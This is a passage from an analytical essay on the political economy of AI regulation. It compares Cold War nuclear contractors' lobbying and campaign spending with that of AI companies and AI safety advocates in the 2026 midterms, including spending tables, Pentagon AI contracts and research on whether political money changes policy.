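Rockwell could ask workers and suppliers to write to Congress about the B-1 because their jobs depended on it. Nuclear work still supports local economies. ICAN puts the outstanding contracts at American nuclear facilities, such as Los Alamos and Savannah River, at more than $250 billion, and the contract to run the Pantex plant in Texas lasts until 2044. Members of Congress from these places have a reason to defend the work, whoever funds their campaigns. But Edward Markey led the fight for the nuclear freeze in the House even though, according to the Washington Monthly, his Massachusetts district depended on the arms build-up for jobs.

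Data centres are the AI industry's most visible local presence, and they tend to turn neighbours against it. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* cites a CNBC survey in which 63 percent of registered voters said they would oppose an AI data centre within ten miles of their homes. Construction creates jobs, but a finished data centre needs far fewer workers than an aircraft factory, so fewer families have a reason to defend it.

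Safety advocates therefore have potential allies in places where arms control campaigners often faced opponents. A county can stop a project by refusing a permit, much as Congress could refuse to fund a missile base. But the developer can build in another county, and residents may drop their opposition if the developer pays for the electricity or moves the site. Local opposition can slow the industry's growth, but it won't by itself produce a law on testing models. In the same survey, a smaller majority, 52 percent, wanted companies to pause advanced AI development until Congress passed rules.

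### Divided companies and mobile employees

Contractors competed fiercely for each weapon, but they had little reason to help a campaign that wanted fewer weapons. The arms control movement had to rely mostly on individual donors. The average gift to Markey's U.S. Committee Against Nuclear War was $22, or about $70 in 2026 money. Matching the $40 million that Anthropic gave Public First Action would take about 570,000 gifts of $70.

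Disagreement among AI companies gives advocates money and technical knowledge that the freeze movement could not get from Lockheed. It also makes bills easier to pass, as when OpenAI and Anthropic supported the audits in Illinois. But the advocates lose some of their independence, because a company is most likely to support rules it finds acceptable, and a movement that relies on its money may hesitate to ask for stricter ones.

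Employees can also put pressure on an AI company. An engineer who wanted Rockwell to give up the B-1 was asking it to cancel work that might pay his salary. AI researchers can usually object to a super PAC without losing their jobs, and rival developers are eager to hire them. The protests at OpenAI contributed to the Brockmans' decision to withhold $25 million from Leading the Future. That is about 2,500 times what a corporate PAC can give a candidate across a primary and a general election.

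Advocates can reach these employees cheaply, but the pressure has limits. It worked on donors who led a research company, which depends on its AI researchers. Andreessen Horowitz is an investment firm and does not depend on AI researchers in the same way, and the firm and its founders gave Leading the Future twice as much as the Brockmans did.

### Campaign law and spending in constant dollars

In the 1980s, a PAC could already give a candidate no more than $5,000 per election, and this limit applied to the contractors' opponents too. The Council for a Livable World acknowledged in a settlement with the Federal Election Commission that it had exceeded the limit in seven cases. Its affiliate PeacePAC mostly collected its donors' cheques to candidates and forwarded them together.

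Even before the 2010 rulings, individuals and PACs could spend freely if they acted independently of a candidate. The Los Angeles Times' *$23-Million Election Tab* (1985) reported that such spending on the 1984 election came to nearly $23 million. The largest individual spender, the businessman Michael Goland, used $419,573 to help defeat Senator Charles Percy. But a contractor could not put its own corporate money into such a campaign, and federal contractors still may not give to super PACs. The rulings mostly helped rich individuals and companies without government contracts, such as investment firms.

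The 19 contractor PACs in the SDI study gave about $6 million, apparently over the three years to March 1986, or about $4 million per two-year election cycle. Consumer prices in 2026 were roughly 3.2 times their 1984 level, so this is about $12.8 million in 2026 dollars.

On the arms control side, Freeze Voter '84, the nuclear freeze campaign's PAC, took in nearly $3.5 million, according to the Swarthmore College Peace Collection's *Freeze Voter Records*. PeacePAC raised $374,000 in 1984. The 2026 totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

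| Group | Original sum | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 19 contractor PACs, per two-year cycle | $4 million given | $12.8 million |
| Freeze Voter '84 and PeacePAC | $3.9 million raised | $12.4 million |
| Leading the Future, 2025–26 | At least $54 million spent | At least $54 million |
| Public First, 2025–26 | More than $63 million spent, by its own count | More than $63 million |

In inflation-adjusted dollars, Leading the Future spent about four times what the contractor PACs gave, and Public First spent about five times what the two arms control PACs raised. The two sides' totals were fairly close in both periods, which is surprising given the contractors' wealth.

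The table makes the arms control side look financially stronger than it was, however, because it leaves out contractors that had no stake in SDI and compares what contractors gave with what arms control groups raised. Freeze Voter had to pay for 20 full-time staff and support 20,000 volunteers out of what it raised, whereas a contractor could cover its PAC's running costs. PeacePAC gave out $101,000 of its $374,000. Markey's committee, which the table omits, raised $1.3 million over about four years but spent $40,000 of it on helping candidates and most of the rest on direct mail. The PACs of Lockheed, Rockwell and General Dynamics alone gave more than $1 million in 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *PACs Donated Record Sum in ‘84, FEC Says* (1985).

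The 2026 totals may also include more than election spending. According to CNBC's count of federal filings, which UA.News summarises, Leading the Future spent about $34 million and groups that favoured stronger safeguards spent $39 million. Together, they spent $73 million independently of candidates, about as much in real terms as all independent spending on the 1984 election.

Safety advocates can now compete in election spending if a few rich donors agree with them. The nuclear freeze campaigners had fewer ways to use such large donations, but they built a volunteer organisation that didn't depend on them. Their results in the 1984 elections were mixed. Freeze Voter's candidates won four of its eight target Senate races and 25 of its 35 target House races, but Reagan easily won re-election.

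### Defence and AI lobbying today

The defence industry still spends far more on lobbying than the companies whose main business is developing AI models. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Political Footprint of the Military Industry* (2024), which uses OpenSecrets data, reports more than $139 million in lobbying spending and 904 lobbyists in 2023. ICAN counted $134 million in lobbying in the United States in 2025 by companies with significant nuclear weapons work. That figure covers both the companies' own lobbying and the firms they hired, so it may count some money twice.

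| Nuclear weapons producer | 2025 lobbying | Technology company | 2025 lobbying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $17.7 million | Meta | $26.3 million |
| General Dynamics | $17.3 million | Alphabet | $16.6 million |
| RTX | $15.9 million | Microsoft | $10.1 million |
| Honeywell | $13.3 million | Nvidia | $5.0 million |
| Boeing | $13.2 million | Anthropic | $3.1 million |
| Northrop Grumman | $9.1 million | OpenAI | $3.0 million |

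Lockheed alone spent nearly three times as much on lobbying as OpenAI and Anthropic together, but the two AI companies' spending is growing faster. Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top* reports that it rose in 2025 by nearly 70 percent at OpenAI and more than 330 percent at Anthropic.

Both columns include spending on multiple issues. If the six weapons producers had divided their lobbying in proportion to revenue, only about $4.8 million of their $86.6 million would have concerned nuclear weapons. The true share is probably higher, because the government is the customer for that work. Meta's total likewise doesn't show how much of its spending concerned AI.

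The AI industry has spent more on elections, however. The defence industry's PACs, employees and related outside groups gave $34.8 million in the 2022 midterms, about $40 million in 2026 prices, and each of the two AI networks spent more than that in 2026. Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026) reports that by May 2026 the defence sector had given members of Congress nearly $5 million that year, much of it to those who influence weapons purchases. Contractors need the same committees every year, so steady lobbying and modest donations suit them, whereas the AI networks tried to influence who would write a law that did not yet exist.

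### What the two industries have in common

Supporters of nuclear weapons warned that the Soviet Union would overtake the United States, and opponents of AI rules now say the same about China. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reported the argument that stricter rules could "cede growth to China". Nuclear freeze campaigners could reply that their proposal bound both the United States and the Soviet Union. An American state's AI safety law can't limit development in China, so advocates have to argue that the rules cost little or make American products more trustworthy.

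Both industries also had help from groups that presented themselves as public advocates. The Reagan Library's list *Organizations Advocating Strong National Defense* includes Accuracy in Media and the American Conservative Union, neither of which existed mainly to sell weapons. Congressman Robert Dornan was president of American Space Frontiers, a PAC that supported SDI. Build American AI is closer to its industry, because it belongs to the Leading the Future network. According to Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*, it has opposed state regulation and urged Congress to adopt the White House framework. Critics can connect it to the AI industry more easily than they could connect the Committee on the Present Danger to the contractors, whose money the Committee refused.

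Former officials work for both industries. The Center for Public Integrity found that 57 of the 137 lobbyists for the top nuclear contractors were former members of Congress and 16 were former defence officials. Anthropic has recently hired from the White House and the Pentagon, but on a much smaller scale. Safety advocates can also hire former officials if they can afford the salaries.

### AI companies as defence contractors

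The contrast looks weaker now that AI companies also work for the Pentagon. In July 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed contracts worth up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including "warfighting", intelligence and logistics, and the prototypes became the basis for tools on the military's classified networks.

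In May 2026 the Pentagon announced wider agreements for classified work with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* also listed Oracle. In August Grok and ChatGPT joined Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

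These contracts don't yet make a frontier developer dependent on the government. A company that only just reached the top tier of the FRONTIER Act would have $5 billion of revenue over three years, and $200 million is 4 percent of that. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of this independence. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models without restriction for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and in March 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk, the first American company to receive that label. Anthropic still had enough money to give Public First Action another $20 million in July. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was close to moving all its classified work off Anthropic's models. A bomber manufacturer in the 1970s could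 hardly have survived a similar break with its main customer so easily.

The objection is stronger on political support. The Pentagon says American leadership in AI is "indispensable to national security", so it now has its own reasons to resist rules that might slow its suppliers. During the Cold War, the military was often the nuclear contractors' most useful ally in Congress. Safety advocates may increasingly face opposition from both the AI industry and the military.

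The government can also hurt a developer by putting pressure on its other customers. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared, without needing a new law, that no company doing business with the Pentagon could have commercial dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic challenged the government's action in court. Because this threat was used against a company that had set limits on military use, advocates can't assume that more government leverage would lead to more safety.

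Military contracts still give Congress one of the opportunities it had with the nuclear contractors. It could use the annual defence bill to bar the Pentagon from buying models whose developers refuse independent audits. The condition would matter more as military sales grew, but a company could still refuse the audits and sell the same model to everyone else.

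## How much the gap in money holds back safety advocates

The industry's financial advantage depends on the kind of spending. In the first half of 2026, large technology companies spent roughly 20 times as much on federal lobbying as the main safety groups, but the two sides' election networks spent similar amounts over the whole campaign. Safety advocates may have more money than the industry for research on catastrophic AI risk, though tax law limits how much of that money they can spend on politics.

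### What safety groups spend on lobbying

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington nonprofit that works on AI rules, reports the most lobbying of the safety groups in the table below. According to Legis1, a service that tracks federal filings, it had spent $2.81 million since April 2024 and had paid three outside firms $980,000.

The total may count those fees twice, because ARI's own reports should already include payments to outside firms. Without the fees, ARI spent $1.83 million over seven quarters, or about $260,000 a quarter. That is close to the $230,000 it reported for the third quarter of 2024 in the U.S. Senate (2024) disclosure database.

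| Group | Reported federal lobbying | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | $1.8 million to $2.8 million | Since April 2024 |
| Center for AI Policy | $531,720 | 2024 to June 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | About $450,000 | Up to March 2026 |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $110,000 or $220,000 | Second quarter of 2026 |
| Encode | $90,000, plus its own staff | Three quarters |

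The figure for the Center for AI Policy comes from Legis1, and the next one comes from Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute*. The Open Philanthropy Action Fund still uses the former name of the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Legis1 found two reports of $110,000 each from the fund's lobbying firm for the same quarter. One may be a duplicate, because $220,000 would be nearly 40 percent of what the firm earned from its 12 clients. Neither report lists a subject, so some of the money may have gone to lobbying on issues other than AI.

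Encode paid its outside firm about $30,000 a quarter, according to Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation*. U.S. Senate records show that Encode also files lobbying reports for its own staff, so its total spending is higher. There is no comparable figure for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the sponsors of SB 1047.

These budgets are small, but they pay for experienced lobbyists. One of ARI's lobbyists had been chief of staff to Senator Amy Klobuchar, and another a senior counsellor at the White House budget office. The Center for AI Policy's three-person team included a lobbyist with more than 16 years' experience in the House. A few lobbyists like these can get to know the committees that write AI bills, though they can't visit every office before a vote.

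At recent rates, the five groups spend between $1.1 million and $1.6 million in half a year, assuming the Future of Life Institute spent all of its $450,000 within two years. Rounding up to $2 million allows for the Action Fund, Encode's staff and smaller groups. OpenAI and Nvidia spent about $4.8 million in the first half of 2026, or 2.4 times that $2 million. The 11 companies and their trade associations in Issue One's count spent $41.8 million, or 21 times the $2 million.

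The first ratio is probably too low because it leaves out Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, and the second is too high because it includes lobbying on taxes, privacy and other issues. Anthropic's spending greatly affects both ratios. *OpenAI, Anthropic Surge to Record Lobbying Spending Ahead of Midterms* put Anthropic's half-year spending at over $3.5 million, which is more than ARI had spent since April 2024.

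Safety groups also lobby in the states, where the totals are even harder to find. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in January. The Secure AI Project, which does not name its donors, told the paper that the public overwhelmingly supported guardrails in every state where the group worked.

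### Research, elections and advertising

The Future of Life Institute spent $17.4 million in 2024, according to Longterm Wiki, about seven times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying that year. It had 29 staff in 2025. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, gave it cryptocurrency worth $665.8 million on paper in 2021, though the institute may have raised a different amount by selling it. Coefficient Giving has funded think tanks and policy fellowships on a similar scale.

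Much of this money can't go into politics. The institute is a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so it may not support candidates. It may lobby only within limits, which are at most $1 million a year for a charity that chooses the expenditure test. A movement can therefore have many researchers but few lobbyists. Companies also pay for policy research, through their own staff and gifts to think tanks, but no public record shows the total.

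The networks had spent nearly the same amount on elections by the end of June. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reported that Leading the Future had spent more than $24 million and Public First $20 million. The table shows the amount of industry money for each dollar on the safety side, first excluding Anthropic and then counting it as a safety donor.

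| Measure | Without Anthropic | Anthropic on the safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying: OpenAI and Nvidia | $2.40 | $0.90 |
| Federal lobbying: Issue One's companies | $19 | $7 |
| Election networks: money they claim to have raised | $2.30 | $1.40 |
| Election networks: Leading the Future's estimated receipts | $1.50 | $0.90 |
| Election networks: spending by their own counts | $0.90 to $2.30 | $0.90 |
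| Public advertising and education: announced sums | Unknown | $0.25 |

The lobbying rows use the $2 million estimate and assume that Issue One's total includes Anthropic. The third and fourth rows assume that Public First Action raised at least $100 million, which is the $80 million it claimed in June plus Anthropic's July gift. The range in the fifth row depends on how much of Anthropic's restricted money is in the network's total. The last row compares Build American AI's $10 million campaign with Anthropic's $40 million for education and policy work, although neither group has shown how much it spent.

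Even with Anthropic's corporate money excluded, some of the donors have ties to the company. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* reported in the spring that six people had given directly to Public First's super PACs, including Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, and Peter Lofgren, another researcher there. By then, the nonprofit had sent the super PACs at least $5.5 million from donors other than Anthropic, whom it would not name.

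Two nonprofits on the industry's side, Build American AI and Innovation Council Action, also do not disclose their donors. Axios reported that Innovation Council Action, which is backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to choose whom to support and oppose. At the time of Transformer's article, however, Public First Action was the only one of the three nonprofits that passed money to super PACs.

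### What research says political money buys

For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues followed 98 issues over four years. They drew the issues at random from lobbying reports, weighted towards the busiest issues, and interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials under Presidents Clinton and Bush. The side with more money was hardly more likely to get its way. One reason was that rich and poor groups often worked on the same side. Another was that about 60 percent of the issues saw no policy change at all, so whoever defended the existing rules usually won.

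Money may still matter, because groups had been lobbying for decades before the study began, and the rules they were defending may already have reflected what richer interests wanted. No federal law requires AI safety audits, so the status quo suits companies that oppose them. In states that have passed a safety law, advocates are defending the status quo.

Kalla and Broockman (2016) tested whether donors get better access to Congress. A liberal political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings with local supporters. It told 64 offices, chosen at random, that the supporters were donors, and told the other 127 that they were constituents. The member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part at 12.5 percent of the offices told to expect donors and 2.4 percent of those told to expect constituents.

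The offices that heard the word "donor" were chosen at random, so the difference can't be due to donors picking friendly politicians. That problem makes studies of donations and defence votes hard to interpret. But the experiment measured access and didn't show that the meetings changed a vote. The numbers were also small, with eight senior meetings against three. Safety advocates who cannot offer donations may have more trouble getting a hearing, but ARI's former Senate chief of staff can probably get one without donating.

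Advertising seems to do less than its cost suggests. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 40 field experiments on campaign contact and added nine of their own. Their best estimate was that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election, when most voters have a party label to go by. They did find effects in primaries and ballot measures, where voters don't have that label. These findings fit the decision by both AI networks to spend mainly on primaries, and they suggest that extra money for November advertising would have done little for either side.

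Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* found that the candidate with more money behind them won 330 of 366 races between two nominees (90 percent). The paper points out that incumbents and favourites raise more, so this figure doesn't show how many candidates won because of the money.

The best comparison for AI lobbying may be climate policy, where an industry also faced rules to prevent future harm. *The Climate Lobby* (Brulle 2018) reports that more than $2 billion was spent on climate lobbying from 2000 to 2016, or 3.9 percent of all federal lobbying spending. Fossil fuel companies, utilities and transport firms outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one. The ratios for AI are higher or lower than that, depending on how many companies one counts.

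Meng and Rode (2019) estimated the effect of such lobbying on the Waxman–Markey bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, which the House passed in 2009 but the Senate never voted on. They used share prices and a prediction market to work out which companies would gain or lose from the bill, and compared this with what each spent on lobbying. Lobbying by companies that expected to lose was more effective than lobbying by those that expected to gain. They estimated that lobbying overall reduced the bill's chance of becoming law from 55 to 42 percent.

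That is a substantial effect, but the bill's chances would still have been only slightly above 50% if nobody had lobbied. The estimate also depends on whether investors judged the bill's prospects correctly. Companies and advocates spent more than $700 million on that bill, and nobody knows whether a few million dollars has a proportionate effect.

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, Culpepper (2011) compared the politics of corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when few voters followed the subject, because legislators and journalists deferred to their expertise. They had less control over subjects that angered the public, such as executive pay. His account implies that the same lobbying budget buys more influence over a technical definition than over an issue that gets wide news coverage.

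Recent studies of AI lobbying measure activity more than results. Tanglis and O'Grady found that the share of federal lobbyists working on AI rose from 11 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023, 24 percent in 2024 and 26 percent in 2025. Software and services companies accounted for the largest part of this work, with 1,448 lobbyists for 200 clients (Tanglis and O'Grady). Growth slowed in 2025, when the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 469, compared with 891 the year before.

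Some of that growth was existing lobbying on appropriations relabelled as AI lobbying, which puts no pressure on a safety bill. Truthout describes defence contractors that added AI to this long-standing work, such as the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls, which tied it to unmanned vessels.

### Why blocking a law costs less than passing one

Suppose a bill called the Model Inspection Act would require yearly audits of large AI developers. To become law, it must clear a House committee, the full House, a Senate committee, the full Senate and the president. If it has an 80 percent chance at each stage (an invented figure), its chance of clearing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent.

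An opponent spends $1 million to win over the chairman of the Senate committee and halves the bill's chance of passing there, from 80 to 40 percent. The chance that the bill becomes law also halves, to 16 percent. To restore it without changing the chairman's mind, the advocates would have to raise the bill's chance at each of the other four stages from 80 to 95 percent. If that costs $1 million a stage, they must spend $4 million to offset the opponent's $1 million.

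| Situation | Odds at each stage | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|
| No campaign | 80% at all five | 33% |
| Opponent works on one committee | 80% at four, 40% at one | 16% |
| Advocates respond at the other stages | 95% at four, 40% at one | 33% |
| Opponent works on two stages, with no response | 80% at three, 40% at two | 8% |

The advocates could also fight in the committee, but the opponent chose that stage because the chairman was easy to persuade. Delay also helps the opponent, since any bill that hasn't passed expires at the end of each two-year Congress.

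In practice, the stages aren't independent, because a scandal or a popular president can carry a bill through all of them. If the same public mood decided every stage, the Model Inspection Act would start with an 80 percent chance overall. The opponent's work in the committee would still halve that to 40 percent, and the advocates couldn't make up the loss at other stages, so they would have to change either the public mood or the committee chairman.

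Meng and Rode estimate a smaller effect than this. They found that lobbying cut the climate bill's chances by about a quarter, which is equivalent to lowering the chance of success at one stage in the example from 80 to 61 percent.

The same arithmetic works against the industry when it asks Congress for preemption, as it did with the moratorium.

### Whether more money would solve the problem

Campaign Legal Center argues that outside spending can decide who mounts a serious campaign, who wins a close race and how the winner votes. Saurav Ghosh, who works on federal campaign finance there, told Scripps News that the AI money was "absolutely working" and would pay off in the new Congress. Supporters of this view can point to the cryptocurrency industry, which got a major law on stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, through Congress after Fairshake's spending in 2024.

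That law doesn't prove that money alone was enough, because the industry also had President Trump's support, few voters were following the subject, and there was little organised opposition. A federal law on AI audits has none of these advantages. By November 2026 safety advocates had roughly matched Leading the Future's election spending, but Congress still had not passed an audit law.

The advocates could also close the narrower lobbying gap fairly cheaply. Matching OpenAI and Nvidia would take about $5.5 million more a year, less than a tenth of the $63 million that Public First says it spent on the midterms. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), which may lobby without a fixed limit, and Anthropic gave its $40 million for education and "policy work". If advocates are weakest in lobbying, that is partly because of how their donors chose to divide the money. The donors may have had good reasons,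 since new members of Congress can sponsor bills for years, but a general shortage of funds doesn't explain the choice.

A shortage of money may have limited Public First's election plans. In July Carson told CNBC that it would spend in 50 to 60 races. It backed 17 congressional candidates, according to NDTV Profit, although the two counts may cover different kinds of races. The network had perhaps $60 million that Anthropic hadn't restricted, plus direct gifts to its super PACs. If it spent all of its $63 million on elections, it had nearly used up the money it was free to spend. Federal filings link a much smaller sum to candidates, so the network may instead have had money left and found few races worth entering.

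Lack of money is a more obvious problem for the small groups. Encode's outside lobbying contract costs about as much per year as one junior employee. Another $500,000 would change what such a group could do, whereas Public First could spend it on a week of television in one primary. Advocates who speak of "the movement's" budget can miss how much the constraint varies between organisations.

### Public attention and allies

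The opposing view is that advocates win when voters care and unusual allies join them, regardless of how much each side spends. Public First Action made a version of this argument in February, when it had much less money than the rival network. It argued that public opinion was on its side, Space Daily reported. The 99 to 1 vote on the moratorium is the best evidence for this view, since governors, children's advocates and musicians did most of the campaigning against it.

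Voters became more worried about AI during 2026. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed new AI data centres near their homes. According to NDTV Profit, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia, a possible presidential candidate, used his victory speech in November to attack technology billionaires who build bunkers while warning that AI could cause human extinction. By repeating the safety advocates' central warning, Ossoff gave them publicity that would be very expensive to buy.

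But AI had to compete with other subjects for voters' attention. In Semblen's analysis, the economy and the cost of living were the most common issue in online political ads that argued a case, appearing in 41 percent of them.

Culpepper's theory therefore predicts that industry money will have more influence over technical clauses than over widely watched questions. Voters and governors are watching whether Congress overrides state laws with nothing in return, and industry money has repeatedly failed to win that fight. Almost nobody outside Washington follows the drafting of rules on what a licensed verifier must check, or which state duties count as "new" under the FRONTIER Act, so the legislators who write those clauses will hear mainly from people paid to be there. New York's governor weakened the RAISE Act at this drafting stage, after the public votes.

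Lobbying money is therefore most useful to advocates just after they have won the public argument. In a safety bill's final month, ten specialists who can read a 269-page draft overnight may help it more than a $10 million advertising campaign would, and they cost much less.

Money can also attract attention, so the two explanations overlap. Anthropic said its second gift was meant to draw more people into the debate on AI policy. Opponents can also draw attention to a candidate by accident. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) judged that the messages from both sides in New York had mainly raised Bores's profile.

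### Money that stays in the bank

The spending totals don't include money the industry could still spend. Leading the Future still had $20 million when the campaign ended, and its spokesman had told Axios in July that its resources would help it build "a deep bench of pro-innovation champions".

AI companies could afford to spend far more. Campaign Legal Center reports that the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025 and, by some measures, had already passed $100 billion in 2026. One percent of $100 billion is $1 billion, which by Semblen's count is about what the 25 largest individual donors to outside groups gave for the whole midterm. AI super PACs spent about $79 million in federal races, or about 2 percent of the $3.69 billion that all outside groups spent.

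A safety network that matches its opponent's budget may therefore only prompt the opponent to spend more. The opponent may hold back, though, because employees may object, as OpenAI's did, and candidates may find the money embarrassing. If AI stays unpopular, the industry's unspent money is also worth less than the same sum would be to a popular cause.

A fund can also influence legislators without spending anything. The attack on Bores cost about $8 million, so $20 million would pay for two more like it. If the network chose two targets at random from 50 legislators considering AI safety bills, each would face a 4 percent chance of an attack. In practice it would choose the most prominent sponsors, so the few legislators willing to lead have much more to fear than a committee member who quietly votes for the bill.

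The claim that the AI industry's unspent money deters politicians from speaking out is plausible, especially after the Bores race, but nobody has a good estimate of how large the effect is.

Safety advocates gained from the same effect. In February, the press widely assumed that Public First would spend Anthropic's first $20 million on elections. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed in the spring that Anthropic had forbidden this, and that neither Anthropic nor Public First had disclosed the restriction until Transformer asked. By then, Public First's super PACs had spent only $3.48 million. Transformer thought the mistaken belief had made Public First's network look like a credible counterweight to Leading the Future and might have given politicians the confidence to support stronger rules.

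This helped the advocates, but it also meant that a group campaigning for transparency left a false impression uncorrected for about two months.

### Dependence on Anthropic

Anthropic provided about 40 percent of Public First Action's money and, if it counts as a safety advocate, nearly two-thirds of the safety side's federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. No other publicly known donor has given nearly as much. This reliance is risky because Anthropic might stop giving, as the Brockmans did on the other side. A new chief executive, a fall in revenue or an agreement with the White House could each lead to that.

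A donor can also influence a group without giving it instructions. Staff who hope for a third gift may decide on their own not to press for liability rules, or for a pause that would close Anthropic's business along with those of other AI companies. Outsiders would see only a campaign that put disclosure first, which an independent group might also have chosen because disclosure rules are easier to pass.

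Opponents can also use a safety group's connection to Anthropic against it. Space Daily reported that David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it frightens the public to obtain rules that favour it. Sacks was a White House official defending a policy that Anthropic opposed, and he offered the same explanation for everything the company did. But the charge is harder for a safety group to rebut when Anthropic is its only named large donor. A legislator who distrusts all AI companies may treat the group's evidence as a competitor's marketing.

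There are good replies to this argument. Public First existed before Anthropic's first gift, and the company has asked for rules that would bind it. Axios reported that organisers attributed the surge of donations in June, none of it from Anthropic, to anger at Leading the Future's attacks. And if the safety side had refused Anthropic's money, it would have had much less to spend on public education in the year when Congress wrote its first detailed AI bills.

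Some of the alternative funders also have ties to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, has personally invested in the company, and several of Public First's named individual donors work there. Buterin's gift to the Future of Life Institute came from cryptocurrency, but the institute's charitable status keeps it out of elections. The unions, churches and children's groups that helped defeat the moratorium have their own money and no stake in any AI developer, but they also have other priorities.

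So far there is little evidence that Anthropic's money has made safety groups ask for less. Their dependence on it would matter more if Congress considered a bill that most advocates wanted and Anthropic opposed. A group that wants to be free to support such a bill needs other donors before the vote. The largest individual donor that Public First's super PACs had disclosed by the spring was Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, who gave $500,000. It would take 80 gifts of that size to replace Anthropic's two.
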